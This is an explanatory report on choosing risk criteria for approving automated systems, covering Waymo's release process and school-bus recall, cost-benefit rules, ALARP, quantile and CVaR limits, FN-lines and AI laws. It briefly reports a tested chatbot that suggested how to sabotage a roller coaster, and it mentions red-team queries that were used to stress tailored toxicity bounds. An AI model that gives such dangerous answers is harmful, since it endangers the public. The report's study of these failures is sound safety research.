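These numbers strongly support positive risk balance as a criterion. If the cars had been kept off the road until they were perfect, and people had driven the same miles with the average human crash rate, there would have been about 841 more crashes with injuries. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA, and other researchers can repeat it. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for crashes that nobody reports to the police, but it doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

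However, the comparison pools many versions of the software, and the next version could be worse. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough without using this comparison, then uses the crash record to check that decision later.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 before any company ran a large driverless service, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US death rate from crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8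 billion miles.

Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and had almost reached 275 million a year later. The first test also requires that nobody died over that distance. Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for deaths, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference from human drivers. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths in 275 million miles, so even a large improvement would be hard to tell from luck. At the past year's pace, the fleet would take another 50 years to reach 8.8 billion miles, although it is growing.

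A developer would also have to start again with each new version of the software. Koopman and Wagner consider full-scale road tests too expensive to repeat before every update. Whoever approves a release therefore has to rely largely on predictions.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to make this judgment.

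| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, rated by probability and worst plausible severity |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement, and the risk from any it has not passed |
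| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangerous actions by other road users, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and how often the car breaks or follows priority rules |
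| Vulnerable road users | All the evidence on pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Performance in foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, sorted partly by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
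| Field safety | Whether monitoring of cars in service finds new risks and leads to action |

Several criteria concern the company's procedures more than the car's driving. Waymo combines the results by judgment because it believes that a single numerical total of all the risks is not currently achievable. Nuclear engineers do calculate such a total for core damage.

Waymo does not publish its targets in the paper. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo measures and what kinds of evidence it uses, but they cannot tell from the criteria how strict Waymo is.

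### The average and the severe cases

Waymo predicts collision risk by combining collisions and near misses from testing and past service with simulations of how those events could have turned out. It then compares the predicted rate with the human rate at each level of severity, so a large drop in minor collisions cannot hide a rise in serious injuries. But rare dangerous situations still add very little to the rate, and Waymo could miss one altogether if it has not yet occurred on the road or in simulation.

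In the high severity assessment, Waymo's engineers check how many of the foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury their tests cover, and how the car performs in them. They also track how quickly new scenarios turn up, because if they keep finding new ones, many others probably remain. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi had no such warning when they settled on a single maximum wave. The assessment is still weaker than a worst-case requirement, because Waymo prioritizes the more frequent scenarios within each group.

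Simulating past crashes can provide evidence about deaths without billions of miles of driving. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests cover situations that had already killed people, so they provide little evidence about mistakes that a human driver would not make.

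Under the rule on bugs, staff consider the worst result a bug could plausibly cause, as well as what happened in the test. Suppose the software loses track of a cyclist for half a second, and the cyclist happens to turn away. The event adds no collision to the average, but the worst plausible result is a death, so staff should treat the bug as serious. They also consider its cause, its effects on the rest of the system and whether it is new. The rule governs how staff handle the bug but, unlike a tail limit, does not cap the probability of a death.

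In its collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already watching the developing conflict, a more demanding standard than the average driver. But it grades scenarios in groups, which is a form of averaging, because good results in some scenarios can make up for worse results in others.

### Who approves a release

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a limit after seeing a disappointing result. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and later reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. A separate team prepares the safety case, the documented argument that the whole process is sound. All of these people work for Waymo,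 so the process depends on the company's willingness to delay its own product.

The Safety Board also decides how to deploy a release. It can leave out a new capability, such as driving in denser fog, or introduce the software to part of the fleet first. It sets a maximum mileage and divides those miles among cities according to how well the company understands each one. Suppose a release contains an undiscovered fault that kills someone once every 100 million miles on average. With a cap of 5 million miles, the chance of a death before the board reconsiders is about 5%. Over 270 million miles, it would be about 93%. The cap gives staff time to find the fault while few people are exposed to it, though it doesn't make each mile safer.

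None of the twelve criteria formally takes precedence over the others, and Waymo seldom finds a risk unreasonable because of one failing indicator. But a single event can stop a release or restrict cars already in service, and Favarò and colleagues say both have happened. The people reviewing the event decide whether it should, with much more room for judgment than aviation's single-failure rule allows.

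### Koopman's objection to relying on the average

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a good average is not enough. Koopman and Widen give a hypothetical case in which driverless cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians, the total would fall to 50, but pedestrian deaths would rise to 40. The average risk would be much lower, but the added risk would fall on pedestrians, many of whom never chose to use the cars.

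Waymo's injury figures show no such shift, since crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, more than injury crashes overall. But crash statistics cannot easily show whether the same is true for smaller groups, such as firefighters at the roadside or children leaving a school bus. They also omit harm that happens without a crash, such as deaths that could result when a robotaxi delays a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, though nobody has definitively shown that any of them injured a person.

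The objection also covers dangerous behaviour that a car repeats. Suppose a study found that rolling slowly through stop signs prevented enough rear-end collisions to improve safety overall. Koopman and Widen think most people would still reject a car programmed to do this, because it would break the law deliberately and might hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect. They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, which could include a positive risk balance alongside limits on particular risks and patterns of harm. They accept that some constraints might reduce the net benefit, or even net safety.

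Favarò and colleagues reply that there is no need to choose between averages and individual events. Waymo uses both, and its criteria cover traffic rules, vulnerable road users and obstruction of other vehicles. Nolte and colleagues reply that existing definitions of risk already allow for more than physical harm, so an assessor can count a violation of the law, or of other things people value, as a harm in itself. They also warn that excessive caution would make the cars less useful.

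These replies show that a developer can take Koopman's concerns into account and still use averages. They don't settle what to do if obeying a rule would lead to more injuries overall. Koopman and Widen would still require the developer to obey the rule, while Waymo's Safety Board would decide under the company's process.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car with this software that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. An existing feature, meant to keep the cars from obstructing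 such vehicles, then made the car drive on while the stop arm was still out.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October after one media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus near children who were getting off. There was no crash. NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

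Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations and wanted the cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the correction was sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). On 2 December, its Safety Board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

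Positive risk balance could not have identified this problem, because a behaviour that causes no collisions does not raise the crash rate. NHTSA still acted, which fits Koopman and Widen's earlier observation that the agency looks for specific defects and patterns of incidents, and has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety. The case also gives Waymo's reply some support, since its Safety Board had a comparison with human drivers and still chose a recall. But Waymo applies its release criteria to safety-relevant updates, so its review presumably missed the behaviour.

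The choice of unit also affects how serious the problem looks. Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, so 12 citations amount to one per 1.5 million miles. Most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, so the failure rate per encounter with one must have been much higher. That rate better measures the danger to a child leaving a bus. Waymo's criterion on traffic rules allows for rates of this kind.

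The violations continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

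The recall addressed a software fault, but here a person's wrong answer led to the same dangerous behaviour. A developer that considers a hazard resolved after fixing one cause can miss the others.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the correction was fully in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

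### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo responded to two other problems in 2026 by limiting where and when its cars drove while it worked on the software. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. It also restricted freeway driving, the agency says, after finding that the cars might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Such restrictions can take effect before engineers have a permanent fix, and they leave the rest of the service running.

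*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, despite earlier corrective measures. In one incident, three cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101. Waymo said that the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt, and it also paused its freeway service in other states. Waymo's published crash comparison could not be used to address California's concern, because the human benchmarks cover only surface streets.

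## Choosing between an average, a tail limit and a worst-case requirement

Waymo's crash record measures average harm, but California restricted the cars because of one dangerous behaviour. An approver who chooses a criterion before seeing the evidence is less likely to collect sound evidence about the wrong kind of risk. Payment System A loses $10 in one request of 1,000 and Payment System B loses $1 million in one request of 100 million, so each has an expected loss of one cent per request. Six types of criterion are in common use, and they compare these two systems differently.

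### Expected loss weighed against benefit

The simplest rule is to approve a system if its benefits exceed its costs, including expected loss. Suppose a payment request is worth five cents to the people it serves and costs one cent to process. After expected loss, A and B each net three cents per request, so under this rule the approver has no reason to prefer either.

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to X-ray images of welds. They compared a human inspector costing £350 per image, an image-recognition model working alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector looks only at welds that the model classifies as cracked or incompletely joined. They assumed that the inspector makes no mistakes and that missing the worst kind of defect costs about £100,000 on average. In a test on 246 images, the model classified two of 64 cracked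 welds as sound. Whether that was good enough depended on the share of welds in a project that had no defects. If cracks were the only defects, the hybrid was the best choice only when that share was above 87.2%.

The rule's main strength is that it takes account of how often each situation arises and how bad each mistake is, and compares a new system with current practice instead of with perfection. It also discourages an operator from spending heavily to prevent a very rare loss when the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

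However, the result can depend heavily on the failure rate, which is the number the approver knows least well. If B's true failure rate is one in ten million, its expected loss is ten cents per request, and the average request does more harm than good. A test of 100,000 requests would probably produce no failure at either rate. Critics also object to treating A and B as equals. A defender of the rule can reply that the approver has undercounted the harm. If a million-dollar loss also causes bankruptcies that do another $4 million of damage, B's expected loss is five cents instead of one. This reply is consistent with the rule, but it requires the approver to estimate the wider damage in dollars.

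### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law also requires an operator to keep reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, takes its definition from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. HSE reports that the Court of Appeal required the owner to weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. The owner may refuse a measure only if its cost, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

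Suppose B handles ten million requests a year, which makes its expected loss $100,000. A second automatic check would cost $150,000 a year and prevent 90% of that loss. The check fails a simple cost-benefit test because it saves only $90,000. But if the approver takes "grossly disproportionate" to mean a cost of more than three times the benefit, the operator must install the check at any price up to $270,000 a year. The law doesn't set a factor, so three is only an illustration.

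A system can meet this test and still be dangerous if nobody knows a practicable way to improve it. Regulators therefore combine ALARP with an upper limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major chemical accidents, divides risks into three regions. A risk is usually intolerable if the chance of death per year is above one in 1,000 for a worker or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and following up-to-date good practice may be enough. For a risk in the middle region, the operator must make a specific case that it is ALARP.

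The test also depends on whose risk the operator counts. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* calls for operators to count both the risk to the people in greatest danger and the risk of an accident with many victims. If a safety measure moves risk onto other people, the operator must subtract that added risk from the measure's benefits.

For AI, ALARP's main advantage is that a developer who has met a numerical limit must still add a cheap safeguard if it would reduce the risk further. Its main difficulty is that the required safeguards change as technology improves. A safeguard that is too expensive when an approver signs off a system may be cheap six months later, so the approval needs a review date.

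### Quantiles

A quantile is the level of loss that a chosen share of requests do not exceed. If 99% of requests lose $5 or less, and no smaller figure would cover that many, the 99% quantile is $5. Banks call this measure "value at risk". A limit on a quantile is the same as a tail limit. Requiring a 99% quantile of at most $5 means that at most 1% of requests may lose more than $5.

Developers can estimate a quantile fairly easily because they only need to count how many test results fall above a line, not know how far above it the worst ones fall. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) used a quantile limit to choose a chatbot's standing instructions. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of its responses would score no more than 0.05 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried 20 sets of instructions on 3,500 user queries and had another model score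 the responses. For each set, they calculated an upper bound on the 92.5% quantile that allowed for an unlucky sample of queries. They rejected every set whose bound exceeded 0.05, then picked the most helpful of the rest.

The set of instructions with the best average helpfulness failed on new queries. Its response at the 92.5% quantile suggested a way to sabotage a roller coaster, while the chatbot refused the same request when given the instructions that passed the test. This is good evidence that choosing by the average can hide unacceptable behaviour. But the rule places no limit on the worst 7.5% of responses, so a service answering a million questions a day could give 75,000 highly toxic answers a day and still comply.

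The method of Zollo and colleagues assumes that test queries resemble those the chatbot will receive. To relax this assumption, they gave more weight to the ordinary queries that most resembled 38,961 hostile ones written by a red team. This gave an upper bound of 0.015 on the median toxicity of responses to the hostile queries. The true median was about 0.0008, so the bound held, while the bound calculated without reweighting was slightly too low. However, a bound on the median doesn't limit the toxicity of the worse half of responses, and later attackers may write different queries.

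A quantile is also seriously limited because it doesn't reflect the size of losses beyond it. At the 99.9999% level, the quantile is $10 for A and zero for B, so an approver would conclude that B is safer. B's quantile would still be zero if its rare loss were $1 billion. A level above 99.999999% would reveal the loss, but an approver might not know in advance to choose one that high.

### Conditional value at risk

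Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share of cases, where the approver picks the share, such as the worst 1%. It therefore rises when the worst losses become larger, even if they don't become more frequent. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer it to a quantile for this reason.

| Worst share of requests | Quantile, A | Quantile, B | CVaR, A | CVaR, B |
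|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| 0.1% | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| One millionth | $10 | $0 | $10 | $10,000 |
| One billionth | $10 | $1 million | $10 | $1 million |

The worst 0.1% of B's requests contains one disaster for every 100,000 requests, so the $1 million loss averages $10 per request, the same as for A. In the worst millionth, there is one disaster for every 100 requests, and the average is $10,000. Whether the average reveals the disaster therefore depends on the share of requests it covers, and a developer's claim to control the tail means little unless the developer also states that share. The average reflects the full size of a disaster only if the share is no larger than the disaster's probability.

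R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that makes CVaR easier to calculate. For a threshold *c*, the formula divides the average amount by which losses exceed *c* (counting zero when they don't) by the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged, then adds *c*. CVaR is the smallest result over all values of *c*. For B's worst millionth, a threshold of zero gives the smallest result, which is B's average loss of one cent divided by one millionth, or $10,000.

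Chen and colleagues used CVaR to filter the output of Llama 2, an older language model from Meta. They generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and a scoring model that takes little compute rejected responses above a toxicity threshold. They set the threshold using 60% of the prompts, allowing for sampling error, and then tested it on the rest. The average toxicity of the worst half, quarter and tenth of cases stayed within the chosen limits. With stricter limits, the system had to generate more responses before one passed. The "human" ratings came from a second scoring model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would agree with them.

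The guarantee applies only while new prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which also controls CVaR directly, has a similar restriction. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by adjusting the threshold after every response, making the filter stricter if recent losses are too high. In tests with Llama 3.2, the average toxicity of the worst 15% of responses stayed close to the target of 0.1 even as the researchers fed in increasingly toxic candidates.

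This method can't prevent a first disaster, because the filter tightens only after someone has measured a loss. The guarantee also weakens quickly for rarer events. By the paper's formulas, CVaR for the worst 15% could still exceed its target by about 0.015 after a million responses. For the worst millionth, the guarantee would be uninformative until the system had given more than 10^22 responses. The method suits frequent, moderate harms such as rude answers, but it wouldn't protect B's customers.

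### Frequency caps by severity

A regulator can set a separate frequency limit for each degree of harm, as aviation does with its severity classes, instead of choosing one level. Structural engineers do something similar. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects such limits from many industries. Under the US standard for structural loads, the target for an ordinary building is about three failures per 100,000 years if the damage is gradual and local, and about seven per ten million years if a collapse would be sudden and widespread.

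Where accidents can kill many people, regulators often draw the limit as a line on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows how often per year an accident kills *N* people or more. Engineers plot these frequencies for a chemical plant, for example, as an FN-curve. The plant meets the criterion if the whole curve lies on or below the line. FN-curves are a version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, with deaths as the measure of damage.

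The Dutch guideline for a hazardous installation is 10^-3/*N*^2 per year:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency per year | About once in | Deaths × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 10^-3/100 = 10^-5 | 100,000 years | 10^-4 |
| 100 or more | 10^-3/10,000 = 10^-7 | 10 million years | 10^-5 |
| 1,000 or more | 10^-3/1,000,000 = 10^-9 | 1 billion years | 10^-6 |

When the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold. If large accidents counted in proportion to their deaths, the frequency would fall only tenfold and the last column would stay the same. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, calls the proportional line risk-neutral and the steeper Dutch line risk-averse.

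According to *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, by Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, the Netherlands first developed this guideline for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to other sites with major hazards. The guideline is not a hard legal limit, so an authority may allow a plant to exceed the line if it explains why. The authority must still justify the risk of a plant that stays below the line.

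#### Why regulators disagree about large accidents

The main argument for the steeper line is that one accident that kills 1,000 people does more harm than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Jonkman and colleagues note that a large accident can shock a whole nation, while many small ones pass almost unnoticed. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, says that the risk to groups can serve as a measure of social disruption. For example, a town that loses its doctors, teachers and many of its families at once may not recover.

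The argument for the proportional line is that each death matters equally to the person who dies. A regulator who spends extra to prevent large accidents may leave more people to die in small ones. The US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams include a proportional line. Ruben Jongejan's thesis *How safe is safe enough?* observes that Dutch policy contains both views. The industrial guideline gives extra weight to large accidents, but the cost-benefit analysis for flood defences gives every death the same weight.

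The difference is large in practice. Jonkman and colleagues estimated in 2010 that Zuid-Holland, a densely populated area, had a one-in-10,000 chance of flooding each year, and that a flood would kill about 1,566 people on average. By their method, floods that kill at least 1,000 people would be about 50,000 times more frequent than the industrial line allows. Nobody proposed evacuating the province, though. The risk people tolerate depends partly on the benefits of living there and the cost of higher dikes, which the industrial line doesn't take into account.

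Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, make a more basic objection: such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Consider two imaginary plants:

- Plant X has nine accidents with 10 deaths per million years, nine with 100 deaths per 100 million years, and nine with 1,000 deaths per 10 billion years.
- Plant Y has two accidents with 1,000 deaths per billion years, and no others.

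X passes the Dutch guideline because its curve stays just below the line everywhere. Y fails because its curve exceeds the line at 1,000 deaths. Yet X kills about 50 times as many people per year on average. Even if the harm of an accident grows with the square of its deaths, X does about a third more harm than Y. The guideline leads to the wrong choice because it limits each point on the curve separately, without limiting the total harm.

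Evans and Verlander would instead minimise average harm, giving large accidents whatever extra weight they deserve. That would rank X and Y correctly. A regulator may still prefer a line, because people who disagree about the exact weights can agree on a few maximum frequencies. For payments, an approver could combine the one-in-a-billion cap on losses above $100,000, which B fails, with a limit of one loss above $5 per 500 requests, which both systems meet.

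### Worst-case requirements

The main advantage of a worst-case requirement, as with design-basis accidents, is that the approver doesn't have to estimate probabilities. If ordinary software blocks every payment above $1,000, the approver doesn't need to know how rarely the model attempts one or who persuaded it to try.

Whether a model can meet a worst-case requirement depends on the declared set. If an approver requires that a chatbot never produce dangerous instructions in response to any possible text, no general-purpose model passes. Language models usually choose each word at random from a list of probabilities in which every word has at least a tiny chance, so any dangerous paragraph is possible after any prompt. Removing the least likely words from the list doesn't solve the problem, because an unlimited set also includes prompts that make the dangerous words likely, such as a request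 to translate a text that already contains them. A tester also couldn't check infinitely many prompts one by one.

A program that always replies "I can't help with that" would pass the worst-case requirement but be useless. Real models would fail it whether they are careful or reckless, so it can't help an approver choose between them.

The approver can make a worst-case requirement workable by limiting the set of inputs, for example to a fixed menu of commands. The approver can also leave the inputs unlimited and apply the requirement to what the system does instead of what the model writes. A $1,000 payment ceiling, for example, holds for every possible prompt because the software that enforces it checks only the amount. The same approach works for file deletion and access to machinery, but not when the text itself is the harm, because no simple check can recognise every dangerous instruction.

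### Harsanyi's case against maximin

Applying worst-case reasoning to every decision means following the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi attacked this rule in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a response to the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker must take the bad job however small the chance of a crash, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever cross a street.

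Maximin shows the same flaw when applied to the payment systems. Suppose engineers reduce B's failure rate to one in 10^15, so that its expected loss is a billionth of a dollar per request. Maximin still selects A because A's worst loss is smaller, even though A loses ten million times as much on average. Harsanyi proposed instead weighing every outcome by its probability and by how much it matters to the people affected. Rawls had defended maximin only for situations in which people can't estimate probabilities reliably, have little to gain beyond a guaranteed minimum, and might otherwise suffer an outcome they could hardly accept.

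Two arguments limit how far Harsanyi's reasoning can guide approval.

The first concerns losses that do not average out. Suppose a shop with $500,000 in capital uses B for a million requests a year. It gains an average of three cents per request, or $30,000 a year, but has about an 18% chance of a million-dollar loss within 20 years. That loss would close the shop, ending its future gains and leaving its customers or creditors to absorb the half it can't pay. A large company that pools thousands of such shops could cover the losses, unless they all happen at once. Jonkman and colleagues describe such a case, the Dutch flood of 1953, which caused about 140 breaches across roughly ten of today's protected areas. Copies of one AI model could likewise fail together after a faulty update.

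An approver using Harsanyi's framework can account for all this by counting bankruptcy, or the collapse of many firms at once, as far worse than the sum of the money lost. The remaining difficulty is practical, because for an unprecedented catastrophe the approver must multiply a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous, disputed loss, and can get almost any answer. A cap on the catastrophe's frequency requires agreement only on the limit, though somebody must still show that the system meets it.

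The second argument is that an adversary may choose the inputs. Harsanyi's traveller faces weather and engine faults, which don't change in response to the choice of job. Thieves do adapt, so B's failure rate in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often it will fail when they attack it. When one side gains what the other loses, it is prudent to plan for the opponent's best move. An approver could try to estimate how many attackers will succeed, since their time, money and skill are limited, but that estimate could become obsolete overnight if someone publishes a phrase that triggers B's loss. Worst-case reasoning is therefore much stronger for a public system that handles money than for one that only trusted staff can use.

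### Pricing ordinary failures and capping the rest

Recent proposals combine the two approaches. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, divide a system's failures into those with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, and those without one, such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data. The name stands for "risk-adjusted deployment efficiency", which they calculate per request:

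net value = *U* − *λ* × (computing + retries + human review + Σ *p*~k~*L*~k~)

Here *U* is the value of correctly completed requests, and *λ* converts damage into the same units. For each type of failure *k* that is weighed against *U*, *p*~k~ is its probability and *L*~k~ is the damage it does. Every other type of failure is left out of the formula and given a maximum probability. The approver rejects any system that exceeds one of these limits, however valuable it is, and picks the system with the highest net value from the rest.

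An approver can both price a failure and cap it. The approver could therefore deduct one cent for expected loss from both A and B, and still exclude B with the cap on losses above $100,000. B would still be excluded if it were ten times more useful, whereas under a pure cost-benefit rule that would be enough to choose B over A.

Abbas and colleagues want regulators, independent reviewers or the affected communities to help draw the line between the two groups and set the limits, because an operator benefits from low prices and loose caps. They also say that *L*~k~ should cover the damage to everyone, not just the operator's refunds and fines. Failures that harm people who never accepted the risk should be capped by default.

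Each cap would apply to every affected group separately. Suppose the cap is one failure per million requests, and the system fails 30 times per million for the 2% of users who write in a minority language and 0.3 times per million for everyone else. The overall rate is about 0.9 per million, which is under the cap, but the rate for minority-language users is 30 times the cap.

Abbas and colleagues propose a framework but did not test it on a working system. Once the risk of a severe failure is under its cap, reducing it further adds nothing to net value, so an operator has no reason to pay for even a cheap improvement. Adding a duty to keep reducing the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would fix this.

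### When each criterion fits

| Criterion | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Expected loss against benefit | Losses are frequent enough to measure, money can make up for them, and no single loss could ruin anyone |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Cheaper safeguards keep appearing, and a separate limit already excludes intolerable risks |
| Quantile | The approver mainly cares how many users get an unacceptable result, and the worst results are not much worse than the limit |
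| Conditional value at risk | Severity varies widely but has a known maximum, and tests can produce enough cases in the chosen share |
| Frequency caps by severity | People can't agree on a price for the worst harms, but engineers can estimate how often they happen |
| Worst-case requirement | An adversary may choose the inputs, or one failure would be unacceptable, and a simple mechanism can enforce the rule |

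When several criteria apply, it makes sense to start with any worst-case requirement that ordinary software can enforce, because enforcing it makes the others easier to meet. If software capped B's payments at $1,000, B's conditional value at risk could not exceed $1,000 at any level, so an approver would no longer have to guess how far into the tail to look.

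## What AI laws and developers' frameworks require

A law or a published company policy may already impose a criterion on the approver. As of December 2026, none of the main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California or New York sets a maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe. They mostly require developers to set, explain and follow their own limits. Developers base those limits mainly on what a model can do.

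| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main condition | Type of criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: new bans on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 | No systems built for this purpose, and effective safeguards on others that could foreseeably do it | Close to a worst-case requirement |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Acceptable risk from each hazard and in total, and tests against thresholds set in advance | Average or tail limit, depending on the thresholds the developer picks |
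| EU Code of Practice: safety chapter | Voluntary | Acceptable risk from each large-scale danger and in total | None prescribed, tail limit optional |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None: states a severity but no probability |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None: states a severity but no probability |
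| Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Company policies | Stronger safeguards as dangerous abilities grow | None: capability thresholds |

### The European Union

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall risk to an acceptable level. This combines the approach of aviation regulators, who limit each hazard, with that of nuclear regulators, who look at the total. The Act doesn't define "acceptable".

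Article 9 also comes closer than any other provision to setting a numerical limit. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires makers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, but makers choose the metrics and the numbers. A company that sells software for reading medical scans could choose an average, such as 95% of scans read correctly, or a tail limit, such as missing at most one dangerous tumour in 1,000.

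These duties don't apply yet. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A listed system that reaches the market before December 2027 is generally exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it later. Delays in writing technical standards, which could eventually specify suitable metrics and thresholds, helped cause the postponement.

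The amendments also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because it lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. A strict worst-case requirement would exclude an image generator that produced one such image after a million attempts to trick it, but under the ban its maker could probably defend it by showing that the safeguards were reasonable.

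The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page includes risks to public health, safety or society as a whole that can spread at scale, but specifies no number of deaths or amount of damage. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect for new models in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to demand information or order a recall since 2 August 2026.

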